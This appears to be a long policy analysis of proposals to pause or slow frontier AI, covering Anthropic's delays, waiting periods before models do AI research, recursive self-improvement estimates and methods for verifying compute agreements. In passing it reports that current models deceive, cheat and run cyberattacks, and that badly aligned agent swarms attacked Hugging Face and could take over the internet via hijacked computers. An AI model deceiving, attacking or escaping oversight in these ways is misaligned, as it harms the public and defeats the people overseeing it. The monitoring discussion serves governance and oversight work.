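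### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks and put the general release of new frontier models on hold. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the hold will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Global News reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Under an exception to the 14-day rule, staff may use a new model for safety work immediately.

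Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 others, including people who lead its work on capabilities. It adds that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

Customers kept access to some very recent models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the hold. The blogger also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see when pretraining starts.

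Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. In a filing to investors on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so even the blogger believes that something was delayed.

Amodei calls the six weeks substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His competitors did not wait, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

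### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei now wants a law to slow the whole industry, but he opposed a pause in 2023 and still does. In his first essay, he explains that the early models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers' need for capable models to study is also a reason to keep existing systems running during a slowdown.

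In September he wrote that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a six-week delay is short compared with the time left.

In his second essay Amodei gives three reasons against a full pause:

1. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
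2. AI will bring great benefits. He has written that it could cure most major diseases in five to 10 years.
3. He believes that companies can build AI safely, because the size of the risk depends on how they build it. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a strong argument against a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They conclude that the halt has to be global, while Amodei concludes that democracies should keep building at a slower pace. The argument is much weaker against a halt that China also joined and that both sides could check.

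Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. He suspects Amodei would still refuse, in which case the second and third reasons have to be enough without the first. Zvi thinks the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't.

### How much would a waiting period slow AI?

Amodei's main alternative would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extended the period, before using a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

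Suppose a developer needs the newest model's help to build the next one, and so can't begin until the wait is over. The table gives the time from one model to the next, using invented building times.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 days | 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |

At the slower building speed, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds 8% to the cycle and a 90-day wait adds 50%. When AI has cut the building time to 30 days, the 90-day wait makes the cycle four times as long. However fast building became, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations of models a year, and a 14-day wait would limit them to about 26.

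The real effect would be smaller, because companies could keep using older models for research during the wait. The wait also limits how often a company can move to a more capable model, but not how much more capable that model can be. A company could still build a model far more capable than its last, and people would then have 90 days to study it before the company used it to help develop the next one.

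Amodei prefers to limit the size of the steps by capability rather than by computing. WPXI quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a threshold would not become outdated as training methods improved, as a computing limit would, but a regulator could only forecast before a training run whether the model would reach it. Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for his thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

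OpenAI proposes thresholds as well, and suggests a measure called perplexity for use alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity suits pretraining better than post-training, because a model can become much better at programming or hacking without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the skills that caused trouble in the summer.

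### Too weak or too strong

Sanders compares AI development to driving toward a cliff, and thinks the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI has a more specific objection. According to Common Dreams, he says that Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but would let companies get dangerously close to it, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The example above partly supports Yoon, because a 90-day wait limits the number of generations a year, but AI progress could still speed up a good deal before reaching that limit.

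Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing a strong bill based on the essay and asking Anthropic to take a public position on it.

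Others think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei plans to align AI without any plan for aligning the officials who could switch it off (quoted in Freedom Bunker). He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so it would not burden small companies today, but it could make it harder for them to catch up with the leaders.

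A full pause would give officials more power than Amodei's plan would. Under the MIRI agreement, officials would track chips and monitor training runs and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the AI race carries a greater risk of abuse of power because it could leave one to 10 people in control of superintelligence.

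## Would AI keep getting more capable with training halted?

If large new training runs were banned, AI companies could still make progress by training their existing models further, letting them reason for longer, giving them better tools or running many copies together. Researchers could also find methods that get more ability out of each permitted training run, perhaps with help from existing models.

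### Better results from the same pretraining

Post-training can make a model much more capable without a new pretraining run. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had used reinforcement learning to raise a pretrained model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71%. A halt that covered only pretraining would have allowed this improvement.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements made after training by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. It reviews methods such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When a method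 needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. They came from particular tests, so a method that gave a factor of five on one test might do nothing on another, and combining two such methods would not necessarily give a factor of 25. Companies have also put far more computing into reinforcement learning since 2023, so post-training no longer always takes little computing.

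*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports a newer measurement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize varied how much Astra reasoned before each move and which program (the "harness") connected it to the games.

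| Reasoning effort | Score with the Standard harness | Score with the Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The middle column shows the effect of longer reasoning. A model reasons by writing out intermediate steps, and each extra token adds computation and another chance to correct a mistake. Going from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 45 points, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

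Changing the harness made a larger difference. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, so Astra could build on its earlier work. Its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The 37 points should not all be counted as new ability. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so tests with the Standard harness may have missed some of what Astra could already do. Either way, this complicates a pause, because a regulator who tested a model with a basic harness could approve it as weak, and its owner could then get much better results by changing the software.

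Existing models can also write some of this software. In a separate ARC Prize test that let Astra run code, Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small libraries for individual games. A ban on better tools from AI companies would therefore not cover the tools that models write during use.

Running many copies helps most when somebody can easily recognise a correct answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

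*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would solve it at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. Making many attempts works well for a program that either passes its tests or fails them, and for hacking, where the attacker knows when he has got in. It works badly for an essay or a business plan, because someone still has to pick the best of the 50. In practice the attempts tend to share the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller than the 92% figure suggests.

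AI companies can run far more copies of a model than their customers can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the difference in computing power at roughly 10,000 times. That is a loose guess, but it is a reason not to judge an existing model's abilities only by what one customer can get from it.

Developers can pass a strong model's abilities to a smaller one through distillation, which means training the smaller model to imitate the strong model's answers. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in 2025. It reported that a distilled model about a twentieth of R1's size scored 72.6% on the same mathematics contest, compared with only 47% for a model of that size trained directly with reinforcement learning.

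A student model is usually less capable than its teacher, so distillation does more to lower the cost of using the best abilities than to extend them. It also needs little computing. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is under a fifth of the level at which MIRI's draft agreement requires approval, so a rule based on computing alone would not cover it.

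### What a fixed cap allows after three years

Algorithmic progress, such as better network designs, cleaner training data and more efficient ways to adjust the weights, loosens a fixed cap over time. Suppose governments cap every new run at 10²⁴ FLOP and methods improve by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap is worth:

*10²⁴ × rᵗ*

The result is the number of FLOP a developer would have needed to produce an equally good model with the methods available when the cap began.

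| Years since the cap began | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

After three years under an unchanged cap, developers could do 27 times as much with the same permitted compute in the threefold case and 216 times as much in the sixfold case. To keep the permitted ability constant, governments would have to cut the cap every year by the same factor. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in the threefold case and 4.6 × 10²¹ in the sixfold case. The smaller figure is in the range that MIRI's draft leaves unsupervised, so universities and small companies would start to need permission for ordinary work.

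Nobody knows the rate well enough to write such a schedule in advance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Its 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. After three years, a capped run would be equivalent to one of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start if progress were at the slow end of that range, and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much, at the fast end.

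A cap might slow this progress. Researchers made the past improvements while training ever larger models, and the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale. Under a cap, researchers couldn't test those methods properly or benefit from them.

Help from AI would instead speed up research. If it doubled the pace, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold, because developers would make two years' progress in one. After three years, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 729 times the original limit.

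### Existing models as AI researchers

Companies already use their models for this research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain could be much larger if Claude also helped with the rest, or smaller if people had to spend a long time checking its work.

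The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

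The result depends a good deal on the choice of data and analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look higher by comparison.

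METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that figure well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the claim that matters most here.

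How Anthropic uses AI matters as much for a pause as how fast its development is accelerating. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, not from AI working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its successor with no human intervention. A law that banned only recursive self-improvement in this sense would not affect the present acceleration. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say in a July 2026 note published by METR that differing definitions of the term have already caused a lot of confusion.

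### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. She treats a model's capability as the product of two things, the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

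*growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency*

Suppose training compute and efficiency each used to add one unit of capability a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still adds one, efficiency must add three, so research on methods has to deliver three times as much as before. Cotra considers a factor of 2 to 3 reasonable, given the uncertainty.

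Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI help doesn't supply more of it. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, and research output grows with the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about 10 times because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work.

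By the same rough sum, freezing training compute would remove one unit of progress and leave the three that come from efficiency. That is 75% of the present pace and one and a half times the pace of two years ago. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the two parts used to be equal and that researchers could keep running experiments and training new models up to the frozen limit. But if it is roughly right, a cap on the size of training runs would not slow AI progress to its speed of two years ago while companies kept using AI for research.

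Direct evidence on the researchers' speed is mixed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's figure. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The gain looks smaller when estimated from code output. In another July note, METR (2026) assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that their code output had grown eightfold. In a model where coding and other work count equally, they would get about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as much done. Other versions of the calculation gave between 2.3 and 2.9. All of these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote so much of it, and they leave out any help AI gives with other tasks.

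An experiment by METR (2026), published in February, found a smaller speedup when it compared how long open-source programmers took on tasks with and without AI. Developers returning from an earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, and that interval also included no gain. METR warns that these figures may leave out the people and tasks that gain most from AI. The figures also concern the tools of late 2025, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models of autumn 2026.

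### When would the process sustain itself?

AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when this loop becomes strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They then multiply the elasticities around the loop to get its overall strength.

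Suppose a discovery makes AI 10% more capable, and the loop has a strength of 0.6. The better AI helps researchers find another 6%, which leads to a further 3.6%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 25%. With a strength of 1.2, the gains would grow each time, from 10% to 12% to 14.4%. These figures are invented and leave out other causes of progress, but they show why a small change in the strength of the loop could have a large effect.

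A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They add that AI might become very good at the benchmarks AI researchers use without becoming equally good at other valuable work, in which case the feedback could speed up gains in test scores more than gains elsewhere.

Their paper is dated 15 September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The two findings are compatible. AI can double the pace of research once without causing it to double again, and a loop with a strength below one still adds to each discovery, as the 25% in the example shows.

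Responding to METR's assessment, Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR saw no important bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. McCandlish points out that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A year of faster progress is weak evidence that explosive progress will continue, but it gives better reason to think a pause must account for what companies do with their existing models.

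The length of each cycle of the feedback loop matters as well as the loop's strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. A compulsory wait before a new model may do AI research, such as Anthropic's 14 days, would prevent such growth if companies obeyed it. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each new model could bring a larger improvement than the last.

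### What else would a pause have to cover?

A pause meant to keep AI near its present level of ability would have to restrict more than pretraining, and each added restriction would have its own drawbacks.

| Also covered by the pause | Cost to ordinary users | Cost to safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training of existing models | Fewer corrections and improvements | Researchers couldn't train dangerous habits out of a model |
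| Distillation | Fewer cheap models and models that run on a phone | Small, though researchers would have fewer cheap models to study |
| Research on better training methods | Slower falls in price | High where the same methods make models safer |
| Use of AI for AI research | Very small | High without an exemption for safety work |
| Long reasoning and many copies | Worse help with difficult problems | Testers might miss what a model can do at full strength |
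| Better tools and surrounding software | Loss of much of what makes AI useful at work | Harder to build monitoring and access controls |

The limit on AI research seems to offer the best tradeoff. It would act on what METR believes is the main cause of the recent acceleration, and someone who uses Claude to write letters or repair a website would hardly notice it. But it would be hard to decide what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks a model to make a data-processing program faster may be helping to train the next model or fixing the company's billing system. Most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from this kind of ordinary assistance, which is harder to spot than an AI system running a project by itself.

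An exemption for safety research would create the same difficulty. Researchers who want to detect deception in a model may need to run experiments, improve training methods and build better tests, and companies could use the results to make stronger models. Inspectors could ask for a written statement of the research's purpose and check samples of the work, but they would need access to company records.

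Public reports wouldn't be enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration then under way. If Anthropic's public report could be out of date while the company was cooperating with outsiders, a less willing company could hide much more.

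Post-training needs a different compromise, because a complete ban would stop repairs. A regulator could allow a company to retrain a model to remove a fault and then compare its abilities before and after. The company could release the repaired version only if it was no more capable in areas such as hacking and AI research. The comparison is the weak point, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As Astra's scores show, the testers would have to use the best available harness, probably one the developer had helped set up.

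Longer reasoning and better tools would be much harder to restrict. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a wide range of people could develop enhancements for frontier models, so regulators would have to watch software firms and hobbyists as well as AI companies. A company can limit how long its own service reasons or how many agents a customer runs, and a law could require this for the most dangerous uses. But the law couldn't enforce the same limits on a model whose weights anyone can download. The practical choice for regulators is to let these improvements continue for most users, and to set the limits on training and AI research low enough to allow for the capability they add.

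## Can a pause last while the same chips keep serving users?

The chips that run an existing AI model can also train a new one. The operator only has to load different software, and nobody outside the building would see a change. A pause that keeps existing systems in use therefore leaves companies and governments with the equipment they would need to break it. Each side has to find out whether the other is using its chips to run existing models or to train new ones.

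Switching the chips off would avoid most of this problem, because a chip without power can't train anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest this only for emergencies, since existing systems may be producing a lot of economic value or supporting critical services. They look for checks that would let permitted work continue, and they assume the opponent is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

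Such checks require a country to declare all its large groups of AI chips, account for what those chips do, and show that the declared uses obey the rules, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). This RAND working paper has not yet had formal peer review.

### Counting and locating the chips

Countries would begin by reporting where their AI data centres are and how many chips each one holds. A central register would list every chip's owner and location, and owners would update it when they sold a chip. Inspectors would then visit and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. If 1% of a large site's chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Cameras and guarded exits would cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have a register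 and inspections running within a year, if they agreed to let inspectors in.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. A first count would have to rely on owners' reports, manufacturers' help and intelligence work. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would introduce its controls in stages.

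Future chips could help inspectors verify where the chips are. Servers around the world would each send a chip a signal and time the reply, and a quick reply would show that the chip was near that server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is at least two years away, because existing chips are probably not secure enough for inspectors to trust the replies.

A count of declared chips doesn't reveal undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the burden of proving a negative among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. A country can prove that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but it has no equally simple way to prove that it has no others.

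The campaign group PauseAI is more optimistic. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that frontier training would be hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and such specialised buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret sites might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. They wouldn't rely on it to find smaller sites, because satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

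Ordinary computers are less of a worry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on widely scattered chips reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret.

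Research takes far less equipment than a frontier training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, can provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Counting chips can therefore support a limit on large training runs much better than it can support a ban on research.

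### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. Operators could log every job, and inspectors could add up the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

How much of a data centre's work can go unaccounted for depends on the limit on training runs. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 690,000 chip-hours, so to rule out such a run the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the month's work. A run the size of GPT-4's would take about 14 million chip-hours, so accounting for just over 80% would be enough.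 If governments kept lowering the limit to offset better training methods, operators would need increasingly exact accounts.

Operators could also write false logs. To check that a logged job happened as described, inspectors could repeat part of it in a separate data centre and see whether the results match. But they would need the code, which some governments may guard as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. Both sides would also have to trust the separate data centre to report only whether the log was right, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

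Another approach is to limit the connections between chips. To train a large model, thousands of chips have to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the weights. A small group of chips can answer a text question on its own, and only has to receive the question and send back the answer. An operator could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

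Scher and Thiergart consider these limits one of the most promising options if governments need checks soon. Existing equipment would need only small changes, and inspectors wouldn't have to see anyone's code. The limits seem to suit a pause with continued use better than the other checks do, because they restrict training directly and leave most text services unaffected. Users might lose some image and video services, which move more data, and the limits might stop working if developers found new ways to train models.

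Inspectors could also measure the electricity a chip uses. During training, the chip works out how to change the model's weights and then changes them, which it doesn't do during inference. These extra steps alter its power use in a recognisable way. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one AI chip and made 930 five-second recordings. From these, their program could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

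The result comes from a single chip, and an operator could make training harder to detect by disguising it. Even without disguise, the test could raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 3% of readings and inspectors took one reading a day from each of 10,000 chips that were only serving users, they would get about 300 false alarms a day. Power readings would be more useful for choosing which jobs to examine than for proving a violation.

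In the longer run, engineers could put a small secure computer beside each AI chip, inside a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. The secure computer could record the chip's work or block forbidden jobs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

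Power readings and slow connections don't show what people use a model for, because a model runs inference whether it is helping with forbidden AI research or writing letters. A pause that also restricts research would need checks on people and on the content of their work.

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible mechanisms for maintaining a pause while the same chips keep serving users. Under the kind of agreement it discusses, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would stop frontier research but could keep serving existing models. Auditors could work full-time inside the companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could scan the companies' code for forbidden experiments and pass suspicious cases to a person.

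Software could also scan people's questions to existing models, and the answers. Many AI companies already do this to detect prohibited uses, so they could add AI research to the list fairly easily. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covered everything would be much harder. Scher also warns that bad actors could misuse some of these mechanisms for surveillance and political repression. Keeping capable models in use makes scanning necessary, so ordinary users would lose some privacy during the pause.

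Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews almost at once. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards. The American programme for reporting financial crime pays 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inconsistent answers in interviews could also reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that the success of both methods would depend on how many accomplices there were and how loyal they were. AI could weaken both methods, because a project that once needed hundreds of researchers might need very few if AI systems did most of the work.

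| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish | When it could start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register and physical count | Declared chips are where their owners say they are | That no hidden chips exist | Within about a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Those chips can't efficiently share a large training run | What people use the models for | Soon, with small changes to equipment |
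| Logs and repeated jobs | A declared job happened as described | What the chips did in unexplained hours | After rivals build a data centre they both trust |
| Power readings | A chip is probably training, or probably isn't | Whether a model's answers help forbidden research | After tests on more kinds of chip |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A secret project exists, if someone reveals it | That no project exists | Almost at once |

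Baker and colleagues recommend using several largely independent checks together. If three checks each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 78% of the time. But the researchers expect that states could evade the checks based on chips and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress on that technology.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could host both experiments and AI systems that do research. Keeping existing systems in use isn't the main cause of this problem, since a hidden data centre would be just as hard to find if every public chatbot were off. However, a continuing trade in chips gives smugglers more to take.

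### What builds up during a pause?

According to the compute overhang argument, a pause could create a danger when it ends, even if nobody cheats. Chips would get better and more numerous during the pause, and once it ended, developers could use all of them at once to train much stronger models.

PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose, who fears that lifting a pause all at once would cause a sudden jump in capabilities, with less time to notice and correct mistakes than if progress had been steady. Computing could keep getting cheaper during the pause. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If this continued, the same money would buy about 16 times as much after 10 years and 256 times as much after 20.

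The number of chips grows as well as their quality. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a leading developer's total computing power doubles every six months, so it would quadruple in a one-year pause. Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Under these assumptions, a company that restarted after a year with its usual share of chips on research would advance twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause.

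PauseAI takes the possibility of an overhang seriously, though it thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It would also pause relevant improvements in computing, which would help only if this limited the number of chips as well as their design. And it wouldn't let development restart until people knew how to build safe AI. That condition would help if governments ended the pause deliberately, but not if an agreement collapsed and everyone started training again at once.

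*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the extra computing power "dry tinder". It warns that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off than before, with more chips, less political will and a smaller lead over competitors. It still concludes that a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

The extra chips could also make a restart safer. After a one-year pause in Gan's example, a company could resume development at its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. But someone would have to hold every developer to that smaller share, so much of the inspection would have to continue after the pause.

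### Income from existing systems

As long as companies could sell access to current models, they could spend the income on adding chips to the stockpile, and they could keep their engineers and data centres ready to restart development.

A halt would also free many of the chips that companies already have. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. A company that moved half its computing power from research to serving users could serve about twice as many, and perhaps earn more during the pause than before it.

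This income lowers the cost of agreeing to a pause. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from existing models and expects the next one to add $20 billion. A pause on development would cost it $20 billion a year, while a ban that also covered existing models would cost it $70 billion. The company would have much more reason to fight or break the wider ban. Governments would face a similar choice, since the wider ban would also take away useful services and tax revenue.

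Spending on chips might also fall during a pause, even if companies kept earning income from existing models. Companies buy many of their chips to develop better models, and a long halt would remove the reason for some of those purchases. How fast the stockpile grew would depend on demand for existing models and on whether investors expected the pause to end.

### How long could two rivals keep an agreement?

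The growth in chips matters even before a pause ends, because it changes how quickly a country that cheated could get ahead. In November, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) modelled this as a game between two countries. The leader is six months ahead, and the follower advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

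At each review of the agreement, a country can pause or secretly advance. Its payoff depends on what its rival does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 each would get if both paused.

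Monitoring can change the outcome. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose whether to comply. If monitoring detects a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and each gets 1.0, the payoff from an open race. If detection comes too late, the country that cheated gets 3.2.

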